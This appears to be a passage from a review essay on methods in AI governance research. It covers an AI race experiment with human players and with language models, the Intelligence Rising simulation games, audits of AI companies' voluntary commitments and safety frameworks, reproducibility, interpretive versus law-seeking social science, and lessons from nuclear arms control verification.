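Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

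Losers kept their small earnings whatever they had done, but a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, someone who won after choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

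If both players stick to one choice throughout, these are the points that one of them can expect:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 per cent, this is a coordination game, like several of the race models, because players do best by matching their rival. At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. But mutual safety is fragile, because players could change their choice from round to round. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice would carry a risk of only 10 per cent, and the player could expect about 99 points instead of 59.

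Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. They registered two main predictions before collecting any data. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. The second was that a player's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. Both predictions failed. People in the two groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

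The experimenters added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This may be an effect of risk, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69 per cent of the new group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in analyses that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

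Since neither prediction had held up, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for another explanation for people's choices. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

Participants who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, as the paper's title says, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. If position made no difference, chance would produce a pattern at least that strong 4.8 per cent of the time, just inside the usual limit of 5 per cent. Excluding players' first choices raises the figure to 11.3 per cent. In rounds after a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is reversed, with players who were ahead choosing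 Unsafe more often.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start. The rules also gave trailing players another reason to gamble. Only winners suffered setbacks, so someone who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk. A company that is behind in AI would have no such protection from a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

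The experiment gives mixed support to theory. Fernández Domingos and Han compared people's choices with an evolutionary model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up written with both experimenters, reports that the main version of this model predicts 98 per cent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 2 per cent when it is 90. People's behaviour didn't change between the two. The model fits better if players copy success only weakly and often switch at random, but then it no longer predicts much. People did tend to answer Unsafe with Unsafe, which agrees with the conclusion of several race models that racing is the best response to a rival who is sure to race. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found similar reciprocity, which makes this result more believable than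 the one about falling behind.

None of this shows that competition makes developers less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone. The players were also anonymous, couldn't talk to each other and were competing for £2. An AI company has investors, lawyers and employees who may object, and a government has allies and voters. Some of these groups would probably strengthen the urge to match a rival, and others would weaken it.

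### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game. People had chosen Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it in 17 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 22 and Claude Opus 5 in 33, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano in 54. Three Google models chose it in 73 to 83 per cent.

Most of the models also varied their play much less than people did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of play, and it found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. These choices were closer to the evolutionary model's predictions than people's were.

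The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Depending on the model, they played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. People's own attitudes to risk were unrelated to how they played.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's response to falling behind depended on how its attitude to risk was described. Without any description, it chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which seemed to confirm the finding about falling behind. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who often chose Unsafe became the leaders, a problem that also affects the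 experiment with people.

Another difficulty is that a model can give valid answers without correctly working out the consequences of its moves. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out how a move changed the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Larger models may do far better. Qwen's play also changed by up to 34 percentage points when the researchers presented the same game with a different story.

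These results are therefore weak evidence of how executives or governments would behave. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but its play followed different patterns. The results are more relevant to AI agents that make competitive decisions for a company, though changing the prompt could reverse them there too.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Simulation games let players do much more than choose between two buttons. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country.

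In each turn, a team chooses up to two actions, from proposing a treaty to launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep these decisions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

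Some events recurred across the games. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Teams spied on one another, companies sided with their home governments, and governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Rival blocs often started negotiating only near the end, when they had too little time to find a deal that satisfied both. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but defections were common. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

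That last event points to a gap in the simpler race models, where a competitor that is behind can only go faster or accept defeat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that a military build-up could be less destabilising than a cyber build-up, perhaps because other teams could see the military one. This fits the result in Fudenberg and Koh's model that secrecy can make restraint impossible. Games are good for finding such possibilities because players think of moves that a modeller left out.

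But a pattern that recurs in a game may come from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early on regulation or foresight, so it isn't surprising that governments usually fell behind. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may also ask each of them in secret whether it wants to comply or defect, which reminds them that cheating is possible. If these rules would produce frequent defections whether or not real governments tend to cheat, then frequent defections are not evidence about real governments, no matter how many games are played with the same rules.

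The 43 games were not independent of one another either. Three people facilitated them, judged the players' moves, helped design the game and wrote the paper with one colleague. They compared notes between games and filled in a record form for only 17. Most players came from similar circles. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Players who had read that companies would race may have acted out that prediction.

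Researchers can rerun a game with one rule changed, which they can't do with history. They could randomly assign groups to versions where inspectors can or can't verify a treaty, then count the defections. The result would still describe players, but it would show whether verification changed their behaviour. In 2023 the designers added a set of policies for governing frontier AI to the game. None of the 43 games used that version, so comparing games with and without those policies would be an obvious place to start.

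### What companies do and what their policies permit

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. They answered the questions using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

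Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But each security measure on the list had been disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal more than they do.

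The scores also depend on how Wang and colleagues designed the questions. They asked seven about public reporting and only two about rewards for people who report flaws, so reporting counts three and a half times as much in the total. Half the companies don't make audio or image models but received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. This added 13 percentage points to each of their totals, as much as Apple's entire score.

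Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, but two people who each said yes at random 53 per cent of the time would agree on about half. Some commitments, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, were too vague to score consistently. Wang and colleagues published every score with a justification and its sources, though, so a critic can change a doubtful answer and recalculate the total.

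In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for dealing with severe risks would let the company do. They judged whether each relevant passage demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action, and for whom. In this scheme, people can work around a request but not a demand. They then compared the risks the framework covers with a list of 24 risk categories compiled by researchers at MIT.

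One analysis found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and demands none. OpenAI's safety advisory group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

The finding about the chief executive is well supported, because the framework explicitly lets leaders act without the advisory group. The finding that the framework demands nothing is less informative. Coggins and colleagues base it partly on the argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard hardly any written policy could demand anything. They also conclude that the framework encourages OpenAI to release systems with a "medium" capability for severe harm, because it dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings, but dropping a rating might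 only permit such releases. They don't report whether a second person, working separately, would have chosen the same labels.

OpenAI's high score from Wang and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because a company can do more than its policy requires. OpenAI tested its models for several risks that the framework leaves out. If its incentives change, it could stop those tests without breaking the policy.

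The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Wallsten reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew an absolute promise not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. Anthropic gave competition as a reason. This is what one would expect from the race models, and it involves a real company with a great deal at stake. But a company may blame its rivals for a change it wanted anyway. Anthropic has also chosen to delay a training run by six weeks, so competition doesn't always determine what it does.

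### How to find out whether a rule works

Wang and colleagues measured what companies did after signing, so their results don't show whether signing changed the companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. The promise may have changed the early signers' behaviour, or the White House may have started with companies that already did most of what it asked. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation.

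According to Wallsten, few studies have tested whether AI summits, codes of conduct or safety institutes change what developers do. Economists have standard methods for such questions, and some would suit the study of AI rules.

One method compares changes over time in two groups. In an invented example, companies that signed the commitments improved from 45 to 53 per cent, while companies that never signed improved from 30 to 36. If both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, signing added only 2 points, even though signatories ended up 17 points ahead. To use this method, researchers need scores from before the commitments, which they could still partly reconstruct from old web pages. They also need companies that didn't sign but otherwise resemble those that did, which are harder to find.

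Another method uses rules that apply only above a cut-off. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Models just above and just below such a limit should otherwise be similar, so a difference in how thoroughly developers tested them would probably be due to the rule. The method fails if developers deliberately stay just below the limit, and there may be too few models near it to compare.

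If a regulator had enough inspectors to visit only half the hospitals or banks that use AI in a given year, it could also choose that half at random and compare their later accident rates with those of the rest. This would be fair, and would cost little more than inspecting the same number chosen any other way. There are too few frontier developers to compare like this, so researchers will probably have to study individual decisions instead.

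### Results that others can reproduce

Even a well-designed study can mislead governments if nobody checks it. In 2010 the economists Reinhart and Rogoff reported that growth fell sharply once a country's foreign debt passed 60 per cent of its national income, and supporters of austerity in Europe cited the finding. Other researchers later found missing data and errors in the calculations. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, use this case to argue that AI research needs stricter standards before policymakers rely on it. They also cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Only 36 per cent of the findings held up, and the effects were on average half as large as in the original studies.

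They recommend preregistration, larger samples and publishing negative results. All three would also help governance research, though not equally.

Preregistration means publishing a prediction and a plan for testing it before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from presenting an explanation they thought of afterwards as a prediction. Because the race experiment was preregistered, readers know that the finding about falling behind came from a search through the data after the predictions had failed, and that someone should test it again on new participants. Without the registered plan, they might have taken the finding for a successful prediction.

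Governance researchers could preregister more of their work now. A team that plans to score companies could publish its questions before reading the companies' documents, then use the same questions every year. When a legislature passes an AI law that takes effect a year later, researchers could name the outcomes they will measure and the companies they will use for comparison before anyone knows the results. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that preregistration makes projects longer and more stressful, but most researchers who have tried it recommend it.

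Larger samples are harder to arrange, but they increase a study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. By a rough calculation, the race experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between its 60 and 90 per cent groups only if the difference was about 8 percentage points or more. To detect 4 points, it would have needed roughly 500 people in each group. It found no difference, but a small one may still exist. Several universities could fairly easily recruit enough people by running the same experiment together. Language models can play thousands of races cheaply, but running one model a thousand times provides more evidence only about that model. Researchers who compare frontier AI companies can't enlarge their sample at all, so they should publish the range of effects that their data can't rule out.

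Negative results are the easiest to start publishing. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, so if ten teams study a licensing rule and only the one that finds a benefit publishes, a government will overestimate the rule's benefit. A journal can prevent this by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone has seen the results. Think tanks don't need a journal's permission and could publish every evaluation they begin.

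## Is AI governance research a matter of interpretation?

Researchers have to decide what something is before they can count or model it. For example, the two people who scored AI companies for Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed because a promise was too vague. Better questions would have reduced the disagreement. But interpretive social scientists think that working out what people mean by their words and actions is the main task of social science.

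### Winks and twitches

The German sociologist Max Weber argued early in the twentieth century that to explain an action, a sociologist has to understand what the person meant by it. To explain why a man is chopping wood, for example, an observer has to know whether he is earning a wage, stocking up for winter or working off his anger. Weber also wanted evidence that people with that motive usually act that way, since a convincing story about a motive may be false.

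The British philosopher Peter Winch went further in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He pointed out that nobody could give or obey a command before people had some idea of what a command was, whereas thunder existed before anyone had a concept of it. Winch concluded that the participants' own rules, not the social scientist, determine which actions are of the same kind. He also thought Weber expected too much of statistics. Statistics may be evidence that an anthropologist has misunderstood a tribe's rituals, but correcting the misunderstanding takes a better interpretation.

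The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz made this approach popular with his essay on "thick description", which opens *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973). He took the phrase and the main example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. A third boy may make the same movement to mock the wink. A thin description reports only the moving eyelid, while a thick one explains what each boy is doing. Geertz therefore wanted the study of culture to look for meaning rather than laws. He compared the work to reading a foreign manuscript that is faded and full of gaps.

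AI companies' actions can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a large training run by six weeks. That is a thin description, which leaves out what the delay meant. Rivals might take the delay as an invitation to slow down, as publicity, or as a cover for technical trouble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms observe each other's speed and respond to it, but the model has no step in which they interpret what they observe, as real executives must do before responding.

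### Taylor's argument

*Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (Taylor, 1971), by the philosopher Charles Taylor, is the most careful defence of the interpretive view. It first describes political scientists who wanted to base their subject on brute data, meaning facts that nobody can question by offering another interpretation. For example, a hand raised at the right moment in a meeting counts as a vote. Voters may also think they are defending free speech or saving their party's honour, but researchers can record these beliefs with a questionnaire and check which answers correlate with which votes. A critic may object that the researchers had to interpret people's politics to write the questions. The usual reply is that the correlation holds however the researchers came up with the questions.

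Taylor accepts that researchers can record votes in this way, but objects that they take voting itself for granted. Marking and counting pieces of paper is voting only if people distinguish a real choice from a forced one. Negotiation likewise requires separate parties who are free to walk away and who can bargain in good or bad faith. In the traditional Japanese village, as Taylor describes it, people valued unanimity so highly that they would have considered their consensus broken if two sides had formed and pursued opposed aims. The villagers' concepts were part of what they were doing, so they were not doing what Western negotiators do under another name. Astronomy is different, because a people's beliefs about the sky do not change the sky itself.

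These concepts belong to a shared practice, so a survey of individual beliefs will miss them. People who share them can still disagree. Taylor thinks the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter partly because each side could fully understand the other.

Taylor also argues that people revise the concepts that make up their politics, and that they may later need terms that nobody has yet. Astronomers, by contrast, can describe the past and future of the solar system with the same variables. A medieval Catholic could not have predicted Puritanism in the terms that historians now use to explain it. If Taylor is right, a law that relates fixed variables will sooner or later describe a practice that people have given up. He concludes that the human sciences mostly explain events after they have happened.

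This rules out exact prediction, but not rough or short-range prediction, since political concepts often stay the same for years. King and colleagues asked only that researchers estimate their uncertainty honestly, so they could accept much of what Taylor says. His argument gives little reason to distrust a forecast of next year's benchmark scores, and much more reason to distrust a forecast of how governments will treat AI in 2070.

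### What people mean by "AI safety"

The term "AI safety" shows how quickly such concepts can change. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer a simple definition, on which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. But they find that many people in the field talk as if its subject were catastrophes from future systems, or treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli have nearly the opposite complaint in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, where they say they think people have stretched "safety" beyond its engineering meaning to cover both milder harms and harms of quite different kinds.

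Researchers also use these words to say which group they belong to. In the blog post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an AI researcher recalls another researcher saying that they worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Anyone counting AI safety institutes by name would then have recorded one fewer. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy worried that the institute's focus would narrow, because "security" in English often suggests protection against an attacker, while "safety" also covers accidents, but it acknowledged that the new name might change nothing. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both, so American and Chinese officials could sign an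 agreement on AI safety and later disagree about what it covers.

Even a count of AI safety papers depends on what "safety" means. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that peer-reviewed research on AI safety dealt with a broad range of concerns. *Whose Safety?* (2026) separated 2,182 safety papers from 4,226 ethics papers and found that the safety research was narrow, with 72 per cent of it on how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. The two reviews probably disagree partly because they defined safety differently. For example, a team that classifies work on discrimination as ethics won't find much of it among its safety papers.

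### Terms that the law has to settle

Legislators can sometimes turn a contested term into brute data. The American executive order of 2023 singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵. Checking whether a model exceeds such a threshold requires little insight. But officials chose the thresholds because they were worried about dangerous capabilities, and a more efficient model may be just as dangerous below them, in which case someone has to ask again what the rule was for.

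SB-1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to take "reasonable care", which is hard to reduce to a number. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same trade do, but they can also find a whole trade careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. If most AI companies start inviting outsiders to test their models, a company that refuses will probably look careless too. A race model that puts precautions on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 leaves out such changes in what counts as reasonable care.

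The legal scholar Urs Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, similarly describes all of AI governance as a field of coexisting laws, ethical principles, technical standards and customs, with many centres of decision-making and no final authority. These norms depend on the culture, politics and older laws around them, so a rule copied from one country may not work in another. The Nordic countries, for example, base their AI policies on their own core values. Gasser leaves the field's boundaries loose because people disagree about what "AI" and "governance" mean.

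Gasser still thinks that countries can be compared. He reports a comparison of 22 national AI strategies that sorts them by how strongly the state intervenes and whether it mainly stimulates or controls AI. He also describes how much lawmakers borrow from one another, which suggests that a researcher who studies one country can learn something about the others.

The European Union has left the details of many requirements in its AI Act to technical standards. For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman attended meetings of the committee that writes these standards and interviewed 16 experts. The experts described a highly diplomatic setting with economic and geopolitical stakes, procedures that are hard to understand, and too few people who know about AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also interviewed people involved and doubts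 that the standards will answer the political questions that lawmakers left open. Someone who read only a finished standard would see a technical specification and could easily miss the bargaining behind it.

### Seventy-five documents about safety

Few outsiders can observe work inside a frontier AI company, so researchers often study what the companies publish. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) asked how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic present the idea of safety to the public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and reviewed the top 25 results. Their final collection had 75 documents, from policy updates to opinion pieces.

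The team used critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how people use language to gain authority and make some arrangements seem normal. One researcher read a random sample of documents and drafted a list of codes (labels for passages), such as "Developer Responsibility". A second researcher helped refine the list. Both then tested it separately on five more documents from each company, revised it, and repeated the process before the first researcher coded everything. The team also looked for patterns in wording and metaphor, considered what the companies had left out, and asked what else a passage might mean.

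De and colleagues found that the companies write a great deal about responsibility, which they divide among themselves, users, governments and civil society. They are much vaguer about accountability, meaning who has to answer for harm after it happens. The companies support some regulation, but Anthropic wants it "as surgical as possible" and Google advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law. They describe safety as work that never ends, because nobody can foresee every use of AI, and Anthropic compares it with monitoring nuclear power stations and test-flying aircraft. De and colleagues conclude that this language makes the companies look like the natural stewards of AI and leaves them room to fail.

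The finding about accountability is the most convincing. The search words made it likely that the documents would mention accountability, but not that the companies would be vague about it. De and colleagues published the documents and the codes, so a critic could look for clear statements they missed.

The claims De and colleagues make about authority are harder to test. Google wrote in one document that companies alone should not set the standards for some contentious uses of AI, because that would be undemocratic. De and colleagues think Google strengthened its authority over everything else by treating these uses as exceptions. They may be right. But if a company claims authority both by resisting oversight and by asking for some, no document could count against the theory. Popper made the same complaint about Adler's. A company that honestly can't predict how people will use its chatbot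 would also write much the same sentences as one that wants an excuse. Internal emails might show which it was, as might comparing what the company wrote with what it did.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies the AI safety community itself, looking at four ways its members develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose moral convictions are hard to separate from its claims to knowledge. Navaie draws a warning about monoculture from their study, since members rely heavily on trust and reputation.

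Interviews suggest that this community is less united. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports the views of 17 experts, who disagreed more than an outsider might expect. As Taylor pointed out, people who share a vocabulary can still disagree about nearly everything they say in it, so both accounts could be true. But the interviews can't show whether the experts share a basic outlook. The interviewer asked what would most reduce existential risk, so that outlook was already in the question.

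### The case for general laws

The philosopher Carl Hempel set out the opposing view in 1942, in *The Function of General Laws in History*. In his view, a historian explains an event by showing that it was to be expected, given earlier conditions and general laws. Historians rarely state these laws, but they still rely on them. Suppose a historian says that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought had ruined them and California seemed to offer a better life. This explanation assumes that people tend to move to places with better living conditions. Hempel allowed that imagining oneself in another person's position can suggest an explanation, but denied that it could confirm one. A historian who can't imagine being paranoid may still be able to use psychology to explain a paranoid ruler's actions.

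The study of corporate documents relies on the assumption that companies tend to define safety in ways that protect their power. Stating this assumption openly lets other people check it. For instance, if universities and charities that build AI describe safety in the same way, the companies' interests probably don't explain the definition.

The philosopher William Dray replied to Hempel in 1957 that historians are often surer of an explanation than of any law behind it. Louis XIV may have died unpopular because his policies harmed France, but it isn't a law that rulers who harm their countries become unpopular, since some have stayed popular. A historian who keeps adding conditions until the law has no exceptions will end up with a law about Louis XIV alone. Dray's objection is strong against laws without exceptions but weaker against claims about what usually happens, which are all that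 most social scientists hope to find.

A more serious worry about interpretation, which Taylor admits, is that nobody can settle a dispute between rival readings. People defend their reading of one passage by appealing to their readings of others, and someone who rejects those as well has no reason to give in, a problem known as the hermeneutical circle. Taylor suggests that the better position is the one from which a person can understand both sides, but he concedes that this argument will persuade only people who already hold that position. He even says that the proper reply to "I don't understand" may be "change yourself". That reply is little help to an official who has a deadline for deciding whether a company's safety policy means what it seems to mean.

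### How interpretive researchers check a reading

In practice, interpretive researchers have more grounds for judging a reading than Taylor's account suggests. The reading has to fit the record, including the parts that are hard to reconcile with it. Coherence isn't enough, since, as Geertz remarked, nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. He also expected a good framework to keep making sense of new events, which is similar to what Lakatos asked of a research programme.

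Researchers also triangulate, checking an interpretation against sources that are unlikely to share the same errors. To find out what the British institute's new name meant, they could compare ministers' speeches, the tests staff ran before and after the change, and interviews with staff who have since left. If the speeches are all about attackers but the tests are the same as before, the name change was probably meant mainly for a political audience.

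As a further check, researchers can disclose their own position. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) discloses that its lead author was the AI governance officer of the company under study and ran a workshop there with eight participants. An officer might want the company to look good, and employees might not speak freely. An outside researcher therefore helped run the workshop and took independent notes, and the company could review the manuscript only for confidential information. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes its authors' academic backgrounds and reports that three of them also work on technical AI safety. Such disclosures give readers an idea of where to look for bias, though they don't remove it.

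Being open about sources is harder in a small field, where readers could easily guess who said what. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies interviewees from the leading companies only by job title and by whether they still work there. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) leaves out even the names of the technologies people discussed. This protects the interviewees, but readers can't check the quotations. A trusted outsider could read the transcripts in confidence, much as vetted reviewers would see sensitive material under Navaie's proposal for AI safety research.

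### Where the two views compete

People who look for meanings and people who look for laws are often answering different questions. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows what follows if a team thinks a rival's success is nearly as bad as a disaster. It can't show whether American or Chinese officials think so, but a good interviewer might find out. Interpretive researchers need numbers too. *Whose Safety?* found by counting that only about 1 per cent of AI safety papers study people, which even a sensitive reading of a few papers couldn't have revealed. Weber asked for both kinds of evidence, and his advice seems better for AI governance than Winch's.

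An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports this with an idea from Herbert Simon, who worked on economics and early AI. People can't take in all the detail of a complicated world, so they rely on models, statistics and prices that leave most of it out. A list of codes for 75 documents also leaves out a lot. Neither side can therefore object to simplification itself, only to the loss of a detail that matters for the question. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes this kind of complaint about the field's thin concepts.

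The two views do compete when both claim to explain the same event, such as Anthropic's decision to withdraw its absolute promise on safeguards. A race modeller would explain the decision by the company's payoffs. An interpretive researcher might find instead that its managers had come to see such promises as plans they could revise whenever they learned something new. If the payoffs explain the decision, Anthropic should be willing to restore the promise once its rivals slow down. If the managers no longer think of a safety policy as a promise, they may keep rewriting it even when no rival is close to catching up.

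## What can historical cases and analogies establish?

A researcher would choose between the two explanations of Anthropic's decision by looking for evidence that fits one better than the other. Historians do the same with older decisions, and some then draw conclusions about AI.

To draw a lesson for AI from a historical case, a researcher has to show what caused the outcome, for example that inspections stopped a country from building a bomb. They also have to show that the same cause would work for AI, which depends on whether AI shares the features that made inspections work. Even if the history is right, the conclusion about AI can be wrong if AI lacks those features.

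One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their nuclear missile bases, so rival powers do sometimes agree to inspections. But it takes much more evidence to show that governments usually agree to inspections, or that they would agree to them for AI.

### Asking every case the same questions

The political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett recommend structured, focused comparison in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005). The researcher writes a list of general questions, asks all of them about every case, and ignores aspects of the cases that don't bear on the problem. Without a fixed list, the researcher can easily describe the inspections under one treaty and the politics behind another, and have nothing to compare.

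Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares three kinds of nuclear agreement in roughly this way:

| Agreements | How countries check compliance | Record up to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons | Countries declare their nuclear material and international inspectors measure it | The original system missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria; a stronger one from the 1990s has no known major failure |
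| American and Russian limits on missiles, with inspections | Each side declares its missiles, and the other checks with satellites and visits | One accusation of serious secret cheating, which the United States made 26 years after the treaty took effect |
| Bans on nuclear tests | A network of 300 sensors picks up sound waves and particles | The sensors detected all six known North Korean tests |

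The table doesn't explain why some systems did better. Monitoring of test bans may have worked because the sensors are good or because a nuclear explosion is very hard to hide. According to Collier (2011) in *Understanding Process Tracing*, comparisons of a few cases therefore need evidence from inside each case. In *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, Bennett likewise describes such evidence as a guard against mistaken inferences.

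### Four tests for a historical claim

Process tracing is the systematic search within a single case for evidence that helps researchers choose between explanations of that case. Researchers commonly use four tests, which differ in how much passing supports a claim and how much failing weakens it. Collier sorted the tests into four boxes but, in a 2019 addendum, recommended newer work that treats their differences as matters of degree. The invented numbers below illustrate this for someone who starts out thinking a claim is as likely true as false.

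| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the claim if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking-gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A claim must pass a hoop test to remain viable, but many false claims also pass. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, though many true claims fail it.

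We can apply this test to the claim in Baker's history that the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 led governments to strengthen nuclear inspections. Until then, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had mainly checked the sites that countries declared. Iraq nearly built a bomb at secret facilities, and the agency found out only after Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared sites.

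Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the agency, said that Iraq was to nuclear inspections what Chernobyl was to safety. His remark is "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, meaning that it supports the claim only slightly, because officials also repeat dramatic stories about changes that had more ordinary causes.

The order of events gives the claim a hoop test. If governments had agreed on the stronger inspections before 1991, the claim would be false. They finished the protocol's template in 1997, so the claim passes. But the Cold War had also ended by then, and better relations between the great powers might have made governments more willing to accept inspectors.

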